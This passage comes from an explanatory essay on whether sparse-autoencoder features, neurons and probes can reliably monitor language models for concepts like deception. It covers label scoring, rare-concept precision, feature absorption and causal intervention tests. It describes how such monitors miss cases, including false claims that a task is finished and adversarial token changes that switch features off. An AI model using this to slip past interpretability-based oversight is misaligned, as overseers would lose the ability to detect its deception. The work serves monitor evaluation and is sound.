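Two directions chosen at random in the 3,072 dimensions of the Gemini model have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, so matches above 0.7 are not accidents. They must come from something the SAEs share, which could be the model or the text. The recovery principle requires only that the activations be sparse sums, and by the algebra above, a random network may be able to preserve such sums from its input. SAEs trained on a random network might therefore agree with one another too, mostly on detectors for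 common tokens. Recurrence is evidence that a feature is not an accident of one run of the tool. To show that the model's training produced the feature, researchers still need to compare against SAEs trained on a random network.

Recurrence is even weaker evidence that a feature corresponds to a human concept. If a model represents the menacing tone of thrillers, SAEs of every size may find that feature, and labelling models may call it "deception" each time. A pattern that no person has noticed would also recur if it were common enough.

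Peng and colleagues hypothesise that people and models may both have to describe a complicated world with a few concepts at a time, which would push them towards the same concepts. They found that 11,000 of 131,072 features were active on similar texts in Gemini and Nemotron, including one for trade tariffs and one for comments in program code. But both models learned from human writing, and the experiment involved no human judgements about which concepts belong together. It also used embedding models, which differ from the models that overseers monitor, and the results have not yet been tested on the residual stream of a language model.

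A feature's failure to recur across SAEs is also weaker evidence than its recurrence. A feature that appears in only one SAE may be an artefact, but it may equally be a real and rare feature that the other SAEs had no room for. If a feature for something like deception in an agent's work failed to recur, that would be weak evidence that it is spurious.

### Using neurons instead

Researchers can avoid artefacts of the extraction tool by studying single neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most single neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,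 Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Both findings go against the common view that superposition makes single neurons unreadable.

If these results hold for other models, they remove one possible source of false features, because a neuron is part of the network and cannot be a product of an SAE's starting weights or sparsity penalty. Two researchers who study the same model will also always have the same list of neurons. Karvonen and colleagues found that labels predicted the activity of SAE features in Gemma models significantly better than the activity of neurons. But such label scores hardly distinguish a trained network from a random one, so they are a poor reason to prefer SAEs.

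The text and the architecture remain possible sources. A neuron in an untrained network can also respond consistently to certain tokens, and people can find patterns in the strongest examples for almost any direction, as they did for BERT. The claim that neurons have one main function therefore needs the same comparison with random weights. That comparison takes little work, since a developer can run the trained and untrained networks on the same text and label their neurons without training any SAEs.

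## Whether the label fits the feature

A feature can come from the model's own training and still have the wrong label. To test a label, we need to know whether the feature is active on each text in a test set and whether the labelled concept applies to that text. Recording the feature's activity is easy. Deciding where the concept applies is harder, and so is choosing texts that would reveal a wrong label.

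### Scoring labels by prediction

The usual methods give a language model the label and have it predict how the feature will behave on new texts. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

In *simulation*, the judge estimates how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the actual strengths. In *detection*, the judge predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the judge predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the feature.

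Detection measures whether the label picks out the right passages, and fuzzing whether it picks out the right tokens. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in contracts, and its label is just "the word 'the'". The label does well on fuzzing, because the correct marks are always on that word. It fails on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the" and the judge marks all of them as matches. Simulation can measure more, since it also covers how strongly the feature is active, but SAE features are inactive on almost every token, so in practice it mostly measures the same thing as fuzzing. It also costs at least five times as much. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation.

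They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described passages that activated the features. The rank correlation between the automatic scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automatic scores are reasonable for sorting labels, but a high score for any one label can easily be wrong.

### When the concept is rare

Suppose a concept applies to 100 texts in a collection of 1,000,000. A feature with that label is active on 90 of them and on 0.1 per cent of the rest:

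| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Concept applies | 90 | 10 |
| Concept doesn't apply | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

A developer who tests the feature on 100 texts with the concept and 100 without it will find that it classifies about 95 per cent of them correctly. On the whole collection, it flags about 1,090 texts, of which only 90 contain the concept. Its recall, the share of texts with the concept that it flags, is 90 per cent, but its precision, the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, is only 8 per cent.

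Whether that is good enough depends on how the flagged texts are used. If a developer's staff review every flagged text, they read about 1,090 texts instead of a million and miss only ten of the cases. But an overseer who concludes from each flag that the model deceived someone will be wrong eleven times in twelve.

A developer can work out the precision from a balanced test if they know how common the concept is. If b is the share of texts to which it applies, r the recall and f the share of other texts that set off a false alarm, then

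precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For half the alarms in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate f would have to be about one in 11,000, and a test on a hundred texts without the concept is too small to distinguish that from one in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that f is no higher than one in 11,000, the developer would need to test about 33,000 such texts without a single false alarm. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests judging high-stakes monitors by their recall at a low false-alarm rate, such as 1 per cent. That is a better measure than overall accuracy, but with a concept this rare, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 false alarms for at most 100 real cases.

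Label scoring usually balances its tests in another way. Paulo and colleagues chose 100 passages on which the feature was active and 100 on which it wasn't. This would expose the feature above, because the concept applies to only about 8 of every 100 texts that activate it, and a strict judge would be wrong about the other 92. But it would miss the opposite fault. Suppose the concept applies to 1,000 texts in the million, and the feature is active on 100 of them and nowhere else. The judge is right about all the active texts. A hundred inactive texts will hardly ever include one of the 900 missed cases, so the judge is right about those too. With a perfect judge, the scores are as follows:

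| | Texts chosen by concept | Texts chosen by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 90 of 100 cases and about 1,000 other texts | 95% | 54% |
| Active on 100 of 1,000 cases and nothing else | 55% | Nearly 100% |

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for such blind spots. They paired units in vision and language models with the concepts that matched them best, then altered the concepts in two ways. One test removed half of a concept's occurrences at random, making it too narrow for the unit. The other added as many false occurrences as there were real ones, making it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. When the concept was too broad, accuracy that gave equal weight to active and inactive inputs fell for only 54 per cent of units. Correlation fell for over 99 per cent of units when the inputs were a random sample,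 but for only 60 per cent when half the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, as in the usual form of simulation.

Only five of the measures passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the feature that scored 95 per cent above, F1 is 0.15 and the correlation is 0.27, so the developer could have seen the problem from either score. The failures came mainly from concepts present in less than a tenth of the inputs. SAE features are much rarer, and according to Paulo and colleagues each is active in less than 0.01 per cent of passages. A random sample of 10,000 passages might contain only one that activates the feature, so researchers keep using balanced tests.

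Labels are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared labels with search patterns that specified the text activating each feature. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a feature might activate on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score even though it is too broad.

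### Labels that many features share

A label can describe a feature accurately without identifying it, because the same label may describe many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured this in a public set of 722 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and a label provided 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

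Some of this sharing is harmless. Each SAE covers one place in the network, so a concept that appears in several layers will need several features. The 101 "plural nouns" features came from 18 places. Many of the experts' labels concerned singular and plural forms, so repetition is probably less common in a random sample of features. But different places don't explain the ten features labelled "she", which all came from one component of one layer. The experts' notes also recorded differences that their labels left out. For example, some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra and others in scientific writing.

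Detection can't reveal this, because it tests each feature separately. All 101 features could score 0.95 with the same label. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, the researcher finds the k other features that are most often active on the same texts. For each of these neighbours, the researcher collects pairs of texts, with t⁺ activating only the feature and t⁻ activating only the neighbour. The judge sees the feature's label and estimates the probability J that the feature is active on each text. The score is

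D = share of pairs with J(t⁺) > J(t⁻), averaged over the k neighbours

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge makes 32 comparisons per feature. McCann defined this score but did not compute it for any labels, so we don't know how well real labels would score.

McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, because it would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009 even where the repetition is harmless, and anyone could raise the score by changing some of the labels to "nouns in the plural".

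Giving two features the same label is a problem for an overseer when the features respond to different things. If one "deception" feature responds to lies told to customers and another to lies told by characters in novels, an alarm on the second is no cause for concern. A low discrimination score would show that both labels need more detail.

### Why a well-labelled feature can miss clear cases

Feature splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one, can leave an SAE with no feature for a whole concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. If someone labels the comma feature "punctuation", it will not activate on any question mark.

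Feature absorption is harder to notice. The SAE has a general feature, but it doesn't activate on some examples because a more specific feature has taken them over. In another example from *Tree SAE*, a feature is active on female names such as Mary and Jane, but stops responding to "Lily" once the SAE learns a separate feature for that name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as any case in which the feature for a broad concept is inactive on part of a narrower concept that belongs to it.

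The sparsity penalty rewards SAEs for doing this, as Chanin and colleagues proved in a result that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. Suppose a model adds a direction w₁ to its activation for every deceptive text and a second direction w₂ only when the deception is a false claim that a task is finished. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is then 0 for honest text, w₁ for most deception and w₁ + w₂ for false claims of finished work. Compare two dictionaries, each with two directions of length 1:

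| | Directions | Strengths for w₁ + w₂ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbs | w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty. Training an SAE that limits the number of active features also favours the second dictionary, because it uses one active feature where the first uses two. In the second dictionary, the general feature is active on every kind of deception except false claims that a task is finished, which may be the kind a developer most wants to catch.

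Every text that activates this feature is deceptive, so the label "deception" looks right to anyone who reads the examples. A detection test would rarely include the deceptive texts that fail to activate it. The other feature is active on those texts, but its label might be "reports of completed tasks". The information is still in the model, because the activation still measures 1 along w₁, and a probe in that direction would detect the lie.

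*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. The rates rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser, so a developer who trains a bigger SAE to get more specific features may also get more gaps in the general ones. Researchers measured these rates against probes for human concepts, but a model might itself treat "Lily" as a special case. The SAE would then be describing the model correctly, though that doesn't help an overseer who relies on the label.

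Researchers are trying to train SAEs that spread one concept across several features less often. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for this, and *Tree SAE* is designed to learn general and specific features together as a hierarchy. A simpler precaution is to match each concept to a group of features instead of one.

### Tests against human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used such groups to compare SAE features with concepts that people had already marked in images. One collection contained bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and the other contained everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 features and worked on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

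For each attribute, the procedure first picks the feature whose activating images best match the images annotated with that attribute. It then sets aside the images this feature covers, picks the feature that best matches the rest, and repeats until adding another feature no longer improves F1. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the annotations better than single features. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute in one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and a few needed more than ten.

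A group can match the annotations for the wrong reason, so they also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After automatic checks and human review, 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. For the birds, the score is

(change in activity for the added attribute) − (change in activity for the removed attribute)

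where "activity" is the share of images in which at least one feature in the attribute's group is active. If the edits raised this share from 20 to 60 per cent for the added attributes and lowered it from 70 to 40 per cent for the removed ones, the score would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Scores for untrained SAEs were close to zero.

The two tests sometimes disagreed. With one type of SAE on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching scores correlated negatively or hardly at all with the response to edits. The feature matched to "sports ball" suggests why. All four of its strongest images were about tennis, but one had no visible ball. If most balls in an annotated test set are tennis balls, the test can't distinguish a feature for balls from a feature for tennis.

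Klotz and colleagues also counted how often an edit changed the activity of groups matched to attributes the edit was not meant to change. This happened in 12 per cent of cases for scenes and 21 per cent for birds. They call these rates low, but 21 per cent seems high for anyone who wants to rely on the labels. The image editor may have caused some of the unwanted changes, since the researchers reviewed a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check and rejected about 11 per cent.

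Human annotations can also test the scoring methods themselves. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, applied detection to images of computer-generated faces, using directions trained to follow known attributes. The attributes' true names scored an F1 of 88.2 per cent, and labels written by a language model scored 85.2 per cent. A correct label can score well below 100 per cent because the direction follows the attribute imperfectly. A small gap between two labels' scores is weak evidence about which one is right.

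A poor score may mean that the label is badly written or that the feature has no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the label. They showed a person five passages, four that activated a feature and one that activated only other features, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30 per cent of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, higher than the automatic label scores achieved. However, the people tested were the researchers themselves, who would be better than most at spotting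 such patterns.

If people can find the odd one out but the label scores badly, the labeller should try again. The odd-one-out test doesn't support any particular label. For example, a feature for menacing fiction would probably pass easily whether it was labelled "menace" or "deception".

### Small changes to the text

Replacing a word with a synonym usually doesn't change which concepts people apply to a sentence. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it changes which SAE features are most active. The study used short texts, mostly of 5 to 30 tokens, and five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. For each text, another language model wrote 50 versions with one word replaced by a synonym. Only 66 to 73 per cent of the most active features stayed the same.

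However, the swaps never switched on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked. They had chosen the features that were most or least active on the original text, which were the least likely to change. It seems that a strongly active feature usually stays active when the wording changes, while the weaker features on the list change. Some of these changes are correct, because a feature for a particular word should switch off when the word disappears.

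Deliberate changes had much larger effects. Li and colleagues searched for single-token changes that would disturb the features. In the largest Gemma SAE, these reduced the overlap with the original features to between 20 and 30 per cent and could switch off about 90 per cent of the features they targeted. Probes on the raw activations, trained to detect properties such as whether a request was harmful, were hardly affected, and the share of cases they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model had therefore kept the concept even though the SAE features changed. But the search targeted the SAE features, so this doesn't show that probes would survive an attack designed for them. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. This weakness matters most when a user has a reason to hide something from the overseer.

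### Starting from the concept

Many of these problems arise because researchers find the feature first and label it afterwards. If the concept is already known, a developer can train a probe for it instead, and comparisons so far mostly favour doing so. Besides the 113 tasks on which SAE features failed to beat raw activations, Peng and colleagues describe a study by Wu and colleagues that tested 500 concepts, using artificial texts that did or did not contain each one. Four simple methods, including a classifier on raw activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than SAE features did. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

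Peng and colleagues reply that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task, because in all of them the researcher specifies the concept in advance. SAEs have done better when the task is to discover unknown concepts, such as those a model represents while it does addition. Peng and colleagues also accept that newer methods are making SAEs more competitive for known concepts.

The distinction fits the evidence, and it counts against some current uses of SAEs. Probes would probably have been a better choice than SAE features when Anthropic looked for matches to its list of concepts for Claude Mythos Preview. The argument also supports using SAEs for discovery less than it may seem to. A feature that nobody was looking for gets its label from the same unreliable procedure as any other, so the SAE has supplied only a hypothesis. To test it, a developer could define the concept, have people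 annotate new texts, and train a probe on the annotated texts.

A probe can also pick up tone or another confound from its training texts, so its name is no more certain than a feature's label until someone tests it on other texts. Training a probe may also succeed for a concept that plays no part in how the model organises its activations. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built features from known concepts for a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They averaged the activations for each value of an attribute, such as Mary as the recipient, and subtracted the overall average. The results depended heavily on which attributes they chose, and they could choose well only because earlier researchers had worked out how the model does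 the task, which no one has done for deception. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the same task worked about as well as these supervised features for editing the model's behaviour, although SAEs also tended to split what looked like one concept into many features.

Rarity is a bigger problem for testing a probe than for training one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that, on a collection of emails, one type of probe trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages often caught a large share of the spam. Balanced data can be useful for training, but the test still has to reflect how rare the concept is in use. Because a probe gives every text a score, the developer can raise the threshold until there are few enough false alarms to investigate, then report how many real cases the probe still catches.

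## Whether the model uses the feature as the concept

A probe can detect deception accurately even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. Suppose two units in a layer always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit predicts the output perfectly, but changing that unit does not affect the output. Only an intervention that changes one unit and not the other can show which one the output depends on.

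*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example and proves more generally that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which the recorded texts' activations never vary, the recordings don't determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

### Silencing part of a brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode a decision from a brain area. The area may contribute to the decision, or it may only receive signals about the decision from elsewhere. To find out which, they stimulate or silence the area.

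Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, studied monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed to track the accumulating evidence, and fluctuations in their activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. But silencing LIP had no measurable effect on those choices.

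Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, separated two signals within the same areas. They recorded from two visual areas, MT and V4, in four monkeys over 14 sessions, then injected a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. The local field potential, a voltage that partly reflects input from other areas, persisted. For each frequency band, they calculated how well its power predicted the monkey's choice, where 0.5 is chance:

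| Signal | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |

The low-gamma signal predicted choices about as well when the local neurons were silenced, so it probably reflects input from elsewhere rather than a cause of the choice. The high-gamma signal disappeared, which is consistent with a causal role but doesn't prove one, because silencing would also remove a signal that local firing produced but no other area used. Silencing also made the monkeys worse at both tasks, so the areas contribute to the judgements. These effects are small, but they show that an area can contribute to a decision even if one of the signals decoded from it does not.

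A null result can also mislead. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of monkeys' brains, covering about one and a half times as much of the area as earlier researchers had. The monkeys were at first biased against choosing targets on the opposite side, but in most sessions the bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. Averaging over a long session could therefore hide the effect. They conclude that an area can have a causal role without being necessary.

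A language model's weights don't change during a test, so it can't relearn a task as the monkeys apparently did. But it may already have several pathways that produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which ablating one component changed little because others compensated, which researchers call the hydra effect.

### Three ways to change a feature

The usual interventions on a feature all make the same kind of edit:

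x′ = x + (v − z)d

Here x is the activation, d is the feature's direction, z is its strength on the current text, and v is the strength the researcher wants. The rest of the activation stays the same. The interventions differ in how the researcher chooses v:

- *Ablation* sets v to zero, or to the feature's average over other texts. It tests whether the model needs the feature.
- *Steering* adds a chosen amount to z. It tests whether more of the feature is enough to change the output.
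- *Interchange intervention* sets v to the feature's strength on another text. It tests whether the model treats the feature as information that differs between the two texts.

Makelov and colleagues applied similar tests to a whole SAE, using the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. To test whether the features are sufficient, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still preferred the right name. To test whether the features are necessary, they replaced the activations with their average plus the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the model still does well, the task depends on something the features leave out. In another test, they edited only the features whose descriptions matched the information to be changed, so bad descriptions lower the score.

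The sign of a direction matters for interventions, although researchers often ignore it when they match features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small model in which the best match for a true feature pointed the opposite way. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, where the model cuts it off, so the measured effect was exactly zero. A researcher who hadn't checked the sign would have concluded that the feature did nothing.

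### A worked procedure: RAVEL

An intervention that changes the intended answer may also change many others, so *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for both effects. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

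To test a proposed "continent" feature, the researcher starts with facts that the model already gets right. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value. They then run it on prompts about Paris, and each time replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo:

| Prompt | Normal answer | Correct answer after the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia |
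| "People in Paris speak" | French | French |

The benchmark has two scores. *Cause* is the share of interchanges that change the target attribute to the other city's value. *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Suppose the interchange changes the continent in 80 per cent of cases, and leaves the language unchanged in 90 per cent and the time zone unchanged in 50 per cent. Cause is then 0.8, Iso is 0.7 and the overall score is 0.75.

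Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features in Llama2-7B. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions by training on interchanges until copying the feature produces the desired answer. A multi-task version also trains the directions to leave other attributes alone. These are some of the overall scores, in per cent:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
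|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score 50 per cent by these formulas, because Cause would be 0 and Iso would be 1. The scores for SAE features and probes are therefore poor, and Cause and Iso are more informative separately. The SAEs were early ones with about 16,000 features, and their reconstruction errors may have lowered the scores. Trained SAEs have since done better on a version of this test, but so have SAEs whose decoders stayed close to random directions.

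When a method fails to separate two attributes, the cause may be the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. If a model stores two concepts together, no feature can change one without changing the other, and an overseer should not expect to find a separate label for each.

The same procedure could test a "deception" feature on the pair of refund texts in which the agent gives the same reply but is lying in only one. The developer copies the feature's value from the honest text into the deceptive one, then questions the model. The model's answer to "Was the agent honest?" should change, but its answers to "How much was the refund?" and "Has anyone started the refund?" should not. If its answer about whether anyone has started the refund also changes, the feature may represent the facts about the refund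 instead of the agent's honesty.

### Labels that predict activity but not effects

A label based on the texts that activate a feature may not predict what happens when someone changes that feature. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested this on labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 when tested by simulation. Only 64 per cent of the examples that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only half of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its label.

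They then ran interchange interventions on groups of neurons with related labels. For example, if a group represents years, replacing its values on "The year after 2023 is" with its values on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words had far more effect, so the labels were at least partly at fault. The researchers also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

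SAE features show a similar gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes, using the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steer the model strongly on a neutral prompt and measure the increase in

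(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Few features in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. One that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no useful effect until the model began repeating "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Another feature promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third.

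Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled how often steering produced the intended tokens. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. But on AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, the same kind of selection raised the score at one layer from 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 1.08 for prompting the model.

The model may still use a feature that has a low output score. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, perhaps because they mainly affect later features instead of particular words. A deception feature that made the model more cautious could easily score low for this reason.

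A feature may affect the output differently in each text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They distinguished *value-like* features, which are tied to stable facts such as a city's country, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying an earlier word. They used these categories instead of dividing features into input and output features.

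Only 25 of 10,632 value-like features with enough data, and three of 239 pointer-like features, changed the scores in one consistent direction. Yet some of these features clearly mattered in a task where the model had to find which label the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine features reduced its accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing other sets of nine similarly active features left it at 94 per cent on average.

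This result suggests that a feature's effect can depend on the text. A feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Likewise, a deception feature might lead the model to warn a customer in one conversation and check a document in another. A good test therefore has to specify the expected change for each text, as RAVEL does. But the result comes from one layer of one small model, and the researchers found no clear pattern for many features.

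If the model's weights are available, a cheaper method than intervening on every feature is to calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each unit changes. Multiplying the planned edit by the gradient predicts its effect:

predicted effect = average of (x′ − x) · gradient

Guo and colleagues tried this on four pairs of models and SAEs. In 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for probes. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage because they read only the last token. They predicted no effect for many features active earlier in the text, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

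In one example, chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by association with the answer barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, which means the feature had been making the correct answer less likely.

### Objections to the causal tests

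The argument from a successful intervention to the use claim has four premises:

1. Changing the feature changes the output as its label predicts.
2. The change leaves the model in a state that ordinary text could produce.
3. The effect travels through a pathway that the model normally uses.
4. The method of finding the feature would not have succeeded on any network whatever.

The experiments above test the first premise. Critics have challenged each of the others.

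**Unreachable states.** Steering often sets a feature far above the values it reaches on ordinary text. Anthropic researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum observed value. When someone asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model's advice changed from walking to walking across a bridge. Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions also failed for most features at five times the maximum. The model's responses to such values may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

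Huang and colleagues answer this objection with interchange interventions, which give a feature only values that it takes on real inputs. This addresses the worry about extreme values, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. After the interchange, the model has a representation of Paris with Tokyo's continent, which ordinary sentences may never produce. The mismatch is smaller when the two texts differ in little besides the concept, as in the refund example.

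**Unused pathways.** An intervention can have the predicted effect by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose unit A is 2 on lies and 0 on honest statements, but no later layer uses it. Unit B is 0 on all ordinary text, but raising it would make the model distrust the speaker. The model normally detects lies through other units. A feature that points halfway between A and B, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), has strength 1.41 on lies and 0 on honest statements, so it seems to detect lies perfectly. Copying its value from a lie to an honest statement changes the two units from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Because unit B rises, the model distrusts the speaker, as the label predicts.

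The feature passes the interchange test although the model never uses it. Ablation doesn't expose the problem either, because it also moves B, changing a lie from (2, 0) to (1, −1). Testing A and B separately does expose it. Changing A alone has no effect, and recordings show that B never varies on ordinary text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends more targeted interventions when several causal explanations fit. In a real network, researchers would also have to check whether the later units take the values they normally take on lies. These checks take more work than most tests of features.

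Interchange interventions are part of a more general method called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, maps each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed that if the mappings are unrestricted, this method can fit an algorithm even to random networks.

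This is possible because a complicated enough mapping can do the computation itself. If a random layer preserves all the information in its input, the mapping can compute from the activation whether a statement is a lie, store the answer in a single variable, and convert any change to that variable into an activation that produces the desired output. The interchange then succeeds even though the network has no concept of lying.

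Researchers can answer this objection by restricting the mapping, for example to directions in activation space, as DAS does. They should also test the mapping on new inputs and run the same search on a random network. Restricting the mapping to directions assumes that the model stores concepts as directions, so the test will miss a concept stored in some other way. The objection is much weaker against a single SAE feature chosen before the test, since nobody can adjust its direction to get the right answer. Choosing the best of thousands of features gives researchers back some of that freedom to fit the result.

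### What a successful intervention shows about meaning

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. It must be active when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the output. Researchers at Anthropic have used steering, which tests the second condition, to check labels they had derived from activity. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with Llama 3.1, steering worked in some cases but depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

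Even reliable steering would not establish the first part. The "hair" feature could make a model write about hair, but the tokens that activated it most were not words for hair. Similarly, a feature that makes a model write angry text controls the model's tone but may not detect anger in anyone else, so an overseer who used it to find angry customers might miss all of them. Researchers who steer models with emotion directions face the same question about what those directions represent.

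A better test uses a case where the two interpretations predict different behaviour. Suppose a customer writes a calm complaint, and a developer replaces the feature's value with the one from a furious version of the complaint. If the feature represents the customer's anger, the model should apologise more and try to calm the customer down. If it represents an angry style of writing, the model should become rude. Either outcome would show that the feature affects the output, but only the apology would support the label "the customer is angry".

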